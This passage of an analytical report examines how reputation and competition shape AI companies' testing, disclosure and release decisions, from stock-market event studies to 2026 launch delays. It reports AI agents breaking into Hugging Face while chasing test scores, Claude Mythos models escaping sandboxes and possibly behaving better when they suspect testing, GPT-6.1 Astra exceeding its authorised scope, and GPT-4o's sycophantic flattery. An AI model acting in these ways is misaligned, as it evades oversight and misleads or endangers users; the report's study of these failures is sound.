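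The formula removes the market's movement, but the result still includes ordinary noise and the effect of any other news about the company. If a share's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points a day, moves of 4 points or more would happen on about 11 trading days a year, with or without an AI failure. The calculation is hardly possible for Anthropic because its shares had traded for only six days before the announcement, at prices between $73.85 and $115.10, which is far too little history to estimate α and β.

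A competitor's gain can also distort the comparison. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) uses the chipmakers Intel and AMD as an example. If bad news about Intel makes AMD's shares rise, an industry index that includes AMD rises too, and measuring Intel against that index exaggerates its loss. Measuring Alphabet's fall after the Bard error against an index that included a Microsoft gain would exaggerate Alphabet's loss in the same way.

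Averaging over many incidents reduces noise, but few AI studies have large samples. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average short-term loss of 21.04% from only five US firms. The average would be about the same if one firm had lost 85% and the other four 5% each. The three-day loss for the financial industry as a whole was 0.13%.

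Other researchers examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. The losses were greater in more recent years. They were also greater for small companies, so the result may have little bearing on Alphabet or Microsoft, where a single product is a small part of the business.

In the older research on cyberattacks, one team first calculated that attacks had cost US-listed companies $277 billion in market value, with a median loss of $123 million per incident. After the team corrected for biases in the usual method, the overall effect was no longer statistically significant. A study of 44,859 news items about corporate misconduct did find losses, which were larger when influential media carried the story and when the misconduct affected the company's finances. The link to finances fits the pattern in companies' filings, where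 harm to outsiders matters most once it threatens to cost the company money.

### Do the penalties last?

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is a useful test because its chatbot, Grok, had two major scandals within about six months. On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update, live for 16 hours, that had made the chatbot echo extremist posts by users.

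The immediate consequences were mild. Poland asked the European Commission to investigate, but xAI released its next model, Grok 4, one day after the posts. Less than a week later, the US defence department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Officials had presumably begun negotiating before the scandal, so the contract doesn't show that they considered the posts unimportant.

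The second scandal did far more direct harm. From late December 2025, people on X used Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, analysed a sample and estimated that Grok had produced about three million such images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

Regulators responded much more strongly this time. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing the images, and the UK regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations into X. xAI first limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers, which critics saw as charging for the abuse, and then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Allmendinger and colleagues note that Ofcom can fine an online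 service up to 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, and the Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its turnover.

Users did not leave Grok in large numbers. Apptopia, an analytics firm, estimated that Grok's share of the US chatbot market rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January, during the scandal. X promotes Grok heavily, so the share might have grown faster without the bad press. The publicity may also have attracted some people who wanted the images.

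Investors were not deterred either. On 6 January, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, more than its target of $15 billion. In February, SpaceX bought xAI at a valuation of $250 billion, but Musk controlled both companies, so the valuation was hardly independent. SpaceX has since listed its shares, but their price also reflects its rocket and satellite businesses, so it doesn't show what Grok's reputation alone has cost.

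xAI may be unusual. Musk has a loyal following and marketed Grok as less restrained than its competitors, so an offensive answer did less damage to the brand than it would have done to a company that sells caution. Still, the change that protected people came after pressure from governments, while usage and funding grew. A company that looked only at those two figures would have had little reason to test Grok's image tools more carefully.

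### The "Race to the Top"

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a good reputation for safety can improve other companies too, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some candidates choose to work there partly because of it, and he asks each of them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He "sometimes" sees a similar effect among customers and the media.

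If a reputation for safety attracts researchers, competition for staff could give AI companies a reason to adopt safety practices that mostly benefit outsiders. Good AI researchers are scarce, so a company that loses three candidates to a rival in one month notices the loss immediately.

Amodei admits that a leading company can push others harder towards safer practices, but also accelerates the development of the technology. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to run two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. He believes Anthropic's own practices are "woefully inadequate", and if so, copying them doesn't make up for the faster race to superintelligence. He also points out that by Amodei's own account, the strategy still works for a company that isn't in the lead, though less powerfully. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends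 on how much Anthropic speeds up its competitors, which nobody has measured.

Mowshowitz also doubts the recruits' explanations. Job candidates at Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they may praise its safety practices whatever their real reasons for applying. Other companies would then overestimate how much those practices matter to candidates. He thinks the effects are usually good anyway, because those companies still end up with useful safeguards. But a company might drop a safeguard after discovering its mistake.

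There is some independent evidence that other developers copy Anthropic's safety commitments. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* notes that other leading developers published safety frameworks after Anthropic introduced the first one in September 2023. They may not have done so to help with recruitment, since the British government was also asking companies for their safety policies before its AI summit that November. More recently, OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to admit embedded evaluators, although Mowshowitz reports that neither company has given them the full access that employees have.

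Rivals can copy a loosened safety promise as easily as a strict one, and Obsolete's main story was about Anthropic loosening one of its own. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, its next level of safeguards, and describe the warning signs to test for before it reached ASL-3. When it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, it had defined capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning signs.

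A safety reputation can also attract people who later leave disappointed. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of that reputation, according to The State of AI, and left the same year. He described its safety work as sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing. One case is weak evidence about thousands of recruits, but it supports Amodei's claim that some people choose an employer for its safety reputation.

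The evidence on customers is weaker. Anthropic markets itself to businesses as the responsible choice, but its quarterly growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to models that compared poorly with OpenAI's. If he is right, customers were responding to model quality, and Anthropic's reputation for safety did not make up for its weaker models.

Some of the best support for Amodei's general idea comes from cases where companies could not choose what the public learned. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after mine operators had to report their safety records in financial filings. They also cite an independent audit that published the error rates of named companies' AI systems for different groups of people. The companies then narrowed the gaps between groups. Amodei's recruits, by contrast, know mostly about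 the practices Anthropic chooses to publicise.

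## How have reputation and competition changed what gets tested and published?

In 2022 Google held back a chatbot partly to protect its reputation, but within months it released one, apparently because it feared falling behind. Since then, OpenAI's testers have had less time with several major models, and some companies have published safety results late or not at all. The evidence for shorter testing is fairly good, but it rarely shows whether companies chose which tests to cut based on reputation.

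### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google announced LaMDA, a chatbot much like ChatGPT, in May 2021 and kept it inside the company. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, two of its creators pressed for a public release, but executives refused because LaMDA didn't meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both left that year and founded their own chatbot company, Character.AI.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. At a staff meeting that December, Google employees asked whether their company had missed an opportunity. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, answered that Google faced much more "reputational risk" from wrong information and was therefore moving "more conservatively than a small startup". Executives rarely give this reason so openly. The reason was sensible because people go to Google to check facts. Google's concern for its reputation also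 protected users, since a chatbot that invents answers misleads them as well as embarrassing its owner.

Google soon risked losing standing by waiting to release AI, as well as by releasing AI that gave wrong answers. In January 2023 the *New York Times* described an internal Google presentation that included plans to "recalibrate" the level of risk the company would accept when releasing AI, and to speed up reviews through a "green lane". Microsoft then put a ChatGPT-style assistant into Bing, and Alphabet's shares fell after the error in the Bard advert. By 2 March, employees were questioning the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about Bard after a demonstration that Mollman (2023) called "demoralizing".

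The change also affected the review of Bard. In April 2023 the *New York Times* reported that two of Google's reviewers had recommended against releasing the chatbot, and that Jen Gennai, who led the review group, had removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and listed more risks. She also argued that because Bard was an experiment, it wasn't the reviewers' job to recommend whether to release it. She told Bloomberg that senior leaders from product, research and business had then approved a limited launch, which took place on 21 March.

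The presentation and the disputed review document are good evidence that Google loosened its process after ChatGPT appeared, but they don't show what senior leaders feared most. The risk of losing search revenue would have been reason enough to hurry, even without any concern for Google's reputation.

### From months to days

OpenAI spent about six months on safety work for GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, though Microsoft was already showing an early version to Bing users in India. For GPT-4o, in May 2024, OpenAI ran the tests required by its new Preparedness Framework in one week.

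The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date and that the company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. Three people said that members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry. One of the three told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process."

A member of the preparedness team gave a more favourable account. He agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but said that a week was enough to complete the tests. His team had rehearsed them beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with executives in April that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. An OpenAI spokesperson denied cutting corners and promised more time in future.

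The fallback plan was a good idea because it let the testers reject the new model without moving the launch date. But it only helped if they could recognise a problem within the week, and the Safety Advisory Group had been warned that it would have little time to study the results. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google's developer conference, and that an analysis after the launch had found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. In its August system card, OpenAI rated persuasion as a borderline medium risk, which its framework permitted. More time might therefore have changed the safeguards without stopping the launch.

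In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that testers had only days to assess OpenAI's next model, o3. Its evidence came from eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested models for it, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers had found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. A current tester called the shorter schedule "reckless", quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

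OpenAI had said it would give models extra training on specialised data to see how much biological help a determined attacker could get from them. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relayed the finding that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. Former staff also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints and then releasing a later version.

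OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing faster. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework OpenAI had just published.

Automation is a reasonable answer for tests with fixed questions, since a company can run thousands of them overnight, but it doesn't speed up an expert who is learning how to manipulate an unfamiliar model. The anonymous testers also have some support from a named organisation. METR wrote in its report on o3 that it had tested the model in a relatively short time.

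Some outside evaluators still had very little time to test models in 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days for Astra but received four. SecureBio cut the scope of its work to fit. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, notes that an independent assessment often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another organisation that tests models, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

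These figures don't show a clear trend, because the six months covers OpenAI's own safety work and the four days covers testing by one outside organisation. OpenAI released Astra nearly four weeks after announcing that it couldn't rule out a Critical cyber capability in the model. Its staff may also have spent much longer on biology than SecureBio did. Still, the four days show that an outside biology test had to fit the launch schedule, even though OpenAI presented the launch as unusually cautious.

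Outside testing can also come after a limited release. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's biology safeguards after OpenAI had already given some customers access, according to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Restricting access makes late testing less dangerous, but testing late still leaves less time to fix a weakness before everyone gets the model. A weakness in the safeguards would have mattered because, without those in OpenAI's API, the model occasionally included potentially hazardous information in its answers.

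The forum post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that legislators set a minimum period for safety testing, starting at 10 calendar days and possibly rising to 90. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and staff could use that version only for safety testing until the period ended. The company would gain less by hurrying, because finishing the tests early would no longer bring the model into use sooner. But it could still test for two days and wait for the other eight, and even the full 10 days fall well short of the AEF-1 figure.

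### The update that flattered its users

In the best-documented case of a company overruling its testers, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model praised bad ideas, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced users' anger and doubt.

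OpenAI published two accounts of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared within days and attributed the behavior to an overemphasis on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is longer and much more useful.

OpenAI had changed how the model learned from feedback, how it used its memory of earlier conversations, and how recent its data was. The company's reinforcement learning scores the model's answers with several reward signals, and this update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

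The update then went through several checks.

| Check | What it looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Ability in maths, coding and chat, plus personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | No reported failure |
| A/B test, which compares versions on a small share of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users liked the update |
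| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether the model behaved well in conversation | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| Dedicated sycophancy test | Excessive flattery and agreement | OpenAI had no such test in its launch process |

The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting flattery because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used users' approval to judge it. Flattery could raise scores in both training and testing, so a good result mostly confirmed that the training had increased users' approval.

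*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the decision about a version of ChatGPT that staff called HH, drawing on *New York Times* interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees said that people in the A/B test preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return every day. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH validated users too readily and did too much to keep them talking. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

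OpenAI gave a slightly different account, writing that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some experts were more worried about tone and style. Both accounts can be true if the team discussed flattery but never recorded it as a formal finding. Either way, the decision-makers had favourable numbers and unfavourable impressions, and they relied on the numbers, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

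Users complained immediately. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI removed the version that people were mocking, but the one it restored, GG, was also too flattering, though less so. Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had that problem, and GG was one of them, but OpenAI didn't want to lose the gains in maths, science and coding.

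### Which risk did the review rank too low?

OpenAI ranked harm to vulnerable users too low. The tests that could block a launch focused on deliberate misuse, but an agreeable chatbot is most dangerous to people who mean no harm but are delusional, lonely or in crisis. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but it used those tests mainly to track progress, and a bad result could not directly block a launch.

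OpenAI had earlier warnings. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher there, tested how its technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." A researcher had described the danger of sycophantic models in 2021, and Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's rules for model behaviour already discouraged it.

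The journalists found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. HH was live for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases. A crisis during a conversation also doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it. The cases are more relevant to the versions that stayed in use. GPT-4o remained the default until August, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which experts found better at recognising users in distress.

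OpenAI based the launch decision on figures that measured whether people liked the product and came back to it. Concern for reputation alone would have been a reason to listen to the Model Behavior team, since the update embarrassed the company. Reputation mattered later, when public ridicule led OpenAI to withdraw HH within days. The less visible harm, in long private conversations, drew no such reaction at first.

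OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, hallucination, deception and reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and publish the known limitations of smaller updates. The GPT-5 system card did report sycophancy results. By the time of Astra, OpenAI could block even internal use of a model based on a behaviour test, though it described that test as protection against harmful actions by the model, a different problem from sycophancy.

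The commercial pressure continued. In October 2025, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Even if a rule lets testers block a launch based on an impression, it is harder for them to use when the whole company has a growth target.

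### Missing and late system cards

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. It told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so wouldn't get its own. When the company added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT a month later, Heidecke said the model introduced no new ways of interacting and was less intelligent than o3.

This argument is fair for catastrophic risk, since a weaker model is unlikely to add a new danger of that kind, but it is less convincing for other harms. The sycophantic update, released 11 days after GPT-4.1, was also a modest change to an existing product, and OpenAI concluded from that episode that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

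Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. It had told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and a card would follow when the model became generally available. But the public could already use the model, and Google was advertising it as its most intelligent. The first card was short and didn't mention Google's safety framework. People had been using the model for weeks before Google disclosed that the model had reached the framework's early-warning threshold for cyberattack capabilities.

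In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its international safety commitments over this release. The company said it had kept them. The two sides disagreed partly over what counts as a release, and Google itself had labelled the model "experimental". OpenAI likewise decided that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. A company that has to publish safety results only for certain categories of model has a reason to put an awkward model in another category.

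Late publication had happened before, and it also happened at other companies. OpenAI published the GPT-4o card almost three months after releasing the model, and xAI published a card for Grok 4 in August 2025, more than a month after release. Researchers can still use a late card, but customers deciding on launch day whether to adopt the model don't have it yet.

OpenAI had a safety summary ready on the day it released Astra, and the summary included several unfavourable results. Reputation may not be the reason, because California now requires large developers to publish some of this information. Companies also still disclose little about their methods in system cards. NPR found that details of how they reached their results could be scant, and Conrad Stosz, who chairs the industry group AI Evaluator Forum, called transparency "quite poor overall". Some outside evaluators provide part of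 the missing detail by publishing their own reports in full, which is how the public learned that SecureBio had only four days.

### A reason not to look

A promise to publish test results can discourage a company from running the test. Let f be the chance that the test finds a serious problem, S what the company saves by finding it early, P the cost of the bad publicity when it publishes the finding, and C the cost of the test. If we ignore any benefit from publishing a clean result, the test pays for the company only when:

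**f × (S − P) > C**

Suppose a safety test costs $3 million and has a 20% chance of finding a problem. Finding the problem early would save the company $50 million, but publishing it would cost $40 million. If the company can keep the result private, it gains $7 million on average by running the test. If it must publish, it loses $1 million on average. If finding the problem would also prevent $100 million of harm to other people, skipping the test costs them $20 million on average. These figures are invented, but companies have this incentive to skip tests whenever bad publicity is expensive and most of the harm falls on outsiders.

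The law and economics scholars Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell analysed this problem for products in general in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). In their model, compulsory disclosure gives customers more of what companies already know, but companies may investigate less because they can no longer keep quiet about bad news. Compulsory and voluntary disclosure have the same effects if companies must pay for all the harm their products cause, whether or not they were careless.

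Several things weaken the incentive. A clean result is good publicity, and if publishing one were worth $2 million in the example, the test would pay for itself again. A company that publishes a problem together with its fix may also lose much less than $40 million. Readers can also weaken the incentive by treating a missing result as a bad sign. If leaving the test out of the system card cost the company $5 million in trust, it would lose less by running the test at a $1 million loss. That only works when readers know which tests to expect, so a standard list of tests, with a reason given for each omission, would help more than a general promise of transparency.

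The same problem can arise when a bad result would delay the company's work. annawang considered requiring developers to wait after each checkpoint before training the next one, but rejected the idea partly because developers would respond by taking fewer checkpoints for testing.

No public document shows an AI company cancelling a test because it would have to publish the result. That motive could explain some gaps, such as OpenAI's failure to repeat its specialised biological training on newer models, but cost could explain this one equally well, since the work needs custom data and outside experts. OpenAI also didn't search ChatGPT conversations for signs of distress in early 2025, when its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material. It could have been avoiding bad news, or it may not have thought of looking.

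### What staff say about reputation

Interview studies can reveal motives that system cards leave out. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations about their work to make AI products fairer and safer. They found that organisations mostly acted when outside forces such as media attention or regulators pushed them. Participants wanted their employers to look for problems before anyone complained.

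Safety staff can therefore use reputational risk to influence decisions, but this risk draws attention to whatever has just caused a scandal and away from hidden weaknesses.

Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 technology workers for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023). The workers struggled to get ethics prioritised when product launches dominated the schedule. Their companies rewarded people for improving metrics, but the workers found their concerns hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they depended on. Those who raised problems could face considerable personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

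The launch of HH two years later fits this description closely. Supporters of the release had a chart of returning users to set against other people's feeling that something was wrong with its tone. An employee with such doubts might be more persuasive by predicting embarrassing headlines than by describing a harm that is hard to measure. Neither study tested whether this works, and it could backfire by teaching managers to drop any safety concern that wouldn't make the news.

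Both samples are small, and people who agree to discuss ethics at work may be more frustrated than their colleagues. Most of the interviews concerned ordinary AI products and took place before companies had formal capability thresholds. Newer accounts come mainly from journalists, whose anonymous sources often have a grievance. The evidence for the OpenAI cases is stronger because the company confirmed the central facts, including the single week of rushed testing for GPT-4o and the decision to launch HH despite its testers' doubts. OpenAI did not give reputation as the reason in either case.

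## When have companies delayed, restricted or cancelled a launch?

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each held back at least one model and gave safety as the reason. Usually they restricted or postponed the release, but OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authority in internal tests. Some of these decisions probably cost a lot of money, but outsiders can rarely tell how much because the companies seldom publish their planned launch dates or expected sales.

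### Options between release and refusal

When staff find a problem late in a safety review, the company can launch as planned, or it can delay, restrict or cancel the launch. It can also combine options, for example by both delaying and restricting the launch.

| Option | Risk it lowers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Stronger misuse classifiers** | Harmful use by ordinary customers | Computing power, and blocked requests from legitimate users |
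| **Withheld capabilities** | Misuse of one dangerous ability | Sales to people who need that ability for good reasons |
| **Restricted access** | Misuse by people the company hasn't vetted | Most of the revenue while the restriction lasts |
| **Slower rollout** | Problems that appear only in real use | Time, and customers who choose a rival meanwhile |
| **Limited internal deployment** | Unauthorised action by the model inside the company | Slower research and engineering |
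| **Cancellation** | Every risk from releasing that version | The revenue from the launch |

Slower rollouts date back to at least 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in stages. It published four sizes of the model over nine months, starting with the smallest, so it could look for problems before releasing the full model.

The first four options mainly protect the public from the model's users. They do little about a model that breaks out of a test, since that can happen before anyone outside the company has access. Even a cancelled model may stay on the company's servers, where staff can keep using it.

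Anthropic combines several options by selling one model under two names. Fable is available to everyone, with misuse classifiers that block high-risk hacking tasks and most biology research. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply for access. When the classifiers block a Fable request, an Opus model answers it instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The block does less harm to Anthropic because the customer still gets an answer.

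More accurate classifiers also block fewer legitimate requests. In early testing of Fable 5.2, the November version, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 and described the safeguards as equally robust. If both claims are true and customers made similar requests to each version, more than half of the old blocks were false alarms.

### April: Claude Mythos Preview

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected organisations. The model had done so well in tests of hacking ability that Anthropic judged a public release too dangerous.

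Attackers were already using weaker models. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign reported in late 2025 in which suspected state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to attempt intrusions into roughly thirty organisations. The model carried out most of the operation on its own.

*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the delay ran from February to June and that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If those dates are right, Anthropic held the model back for weeks before announcing anything, and it can't have earned much praise for its restraint during that time.

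Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group got around the restriction and gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Restricting access reduces the number of people who can misuse a model, but the company still has to secure every account that can reach it. A public warning about the model's abilities also gives intruders a reason to try to break in.

Anthropic is the only source for the February start date, and Amodei said the company lost a lead, but he didn't estimate what it was worth. Outsiders also can't tell whether a slow launch reflects caution or something else. A company short of computing power, for example, would lose little by restricting a model it couldn't have served to everyone anyway.

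### July: the Hugging Face breach changes the priorities

The worry about Mythos Preview was mainly what people might do with it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, without being told to attack the company. METR, which investigated the breach, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Redwood Research, another outside group that OpenAI brought in, attributed the behaviour to the pursuit of a better test score rather than a longer-term scheme (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

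OpenAI had switched off the public version's safeguards as part of the test procedure. Its later tests suggested that those safeguards would have stopped the attack, which would mean that its experiments put the public at greater risk than its released products did.

By September OpenAI required safeguards against severe cyber harm both from malicious users and from models that took unauthorised action on their own. The safeguards against unauthorised model action applied to internal development as well as release, so reviewers needed evidence about the model's own behaviour much earlier than before.

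In one of the tests OpenAI added, an automated reviewer rejects an action the model attempts during ordinary office work. The model passes if it stops or finds a safer way, and fails if it retries a similar command or exploits a weak configuration to get around the reviewer. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around the reviewer. OpenAI also reported that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

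Anthropic made similar changes after its own incidents, one of them during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Claude Mythos 5 kept treating its environment as a simulation even after finding evidence of a live internet connection. According to Nolan, Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, and built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test. It had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

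Later models did much better in Anthropic's tests. The company tested them in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But the newest model also said more often than any other recent Claude model that it suspected it was being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model behaving better when it thinks it is being watched, and Anthropic accepts that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

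The breach made unauthorised action a higher priority as both a technical and a reputational risk. The technical risk had existed before July, but a second public break-in would now be much more embarrassing than the first, so it is hard to tell which concern persuaded executives to pay for the new tests. Misuse remained a priority, and Anthropic later gave it as the reason for pausing releases.

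### August and September: GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI warned that Astra might have a Critical cyber capability, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. It paused some internal work and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and began the release two days later.

OpenAI used nearly every option short of cancelling the launch. It limited the most advanced cyber work, monitored the model's actions, and made the model refuse more requests from accounts it considered risky. When the monitoring interrupts a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user may have to review the suspicious action before continuing. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops.

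OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. The stated reason was to prevent both misuse and unauthorised action. OpenAI also kept a large training run for future versions on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs for longer.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also prevent defenders from doing some legitimate work to fix weaknesses. OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive use, but until then a hospital's security team might lack the model's best abilities. If attackers already have another capable model, withholding this one can increase some risks while lowering others.

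OpenAI did not publish the release date it had planned before August, the sales it lost or the cost of monitoring the public version. Any delay after the first warning therefore lasted at most 27 days, the time between that warning and the release, and the company may have needed many of those days to finish the model anyway.

### Meta's delay of Muse

Meta's decision to delay a Muse model is the least documented. KTVU lists an incident, dated 5 August, in which Meta's Muse model broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test by Irregular, a security start-up. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that had let the model reach the internet. In September, ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg had cited Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns, while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

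The break-in may have caused the delay, but the dates alone don't prove it. There is no public account of what the safety review found, what Meta changed before going ahead or how long the model waited, so Meta could have lost a few days or a few months of sales. The example was also useful to Zuckerberg, because a chief executive who has delayed a launch voluntarily can argue that he doesn't need to be forced to.

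### September: GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. KTVU also reported that OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

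Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it was far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its scope. Evidently, an improvement in one version may not carry over to the next, so a team that had skipped the test because the previous model passed it would have missed the problem.

The Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called the decision a delay, which was accurate for OpenAI's product line. By early December OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, called the latest frontier model, though he thought it had got worse in many practical ways. OpenAI therefore cancelled one version but had a new flagship within about two months of the planned date.

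Those two months still mattered. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November and cut the price from $10 to $8 per million input tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads. In *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*, Goel described GPT-6 Astra, then two months old, as Fable 5.2's main competitor.

The reports leave out how often GPT-6.1 exceeded its authority, what result would have been acceptable, and whether staff kept using the model internally. They also can't show whether OpenAI later fixed the behaviour or relaxed the standard. Scores for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tests would help answer that.

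### November: Anthropic's four measures

On 30 November Amodei described several ways in which Anthropic had slowed itself down. Press reports often ran them together.

| Measure | What it holds up | Stated purpose | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Release pause** | General release of new frontier models | Improving misuse classifiers | When Anthropic considers the classifiers good enough |
| **Internal limit** | Full internal deployment of one frontier model | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls | No date given |
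| **Training delay** | Pretraining of the next model, moved from November to January | Better security for the weights, and better alignment | After at least six weeks, or later if progress is too slow |
| **Waiting period** | Use of a newly trained model in research on future models | Limiting AI's role in improving its successors | 14 days after training |

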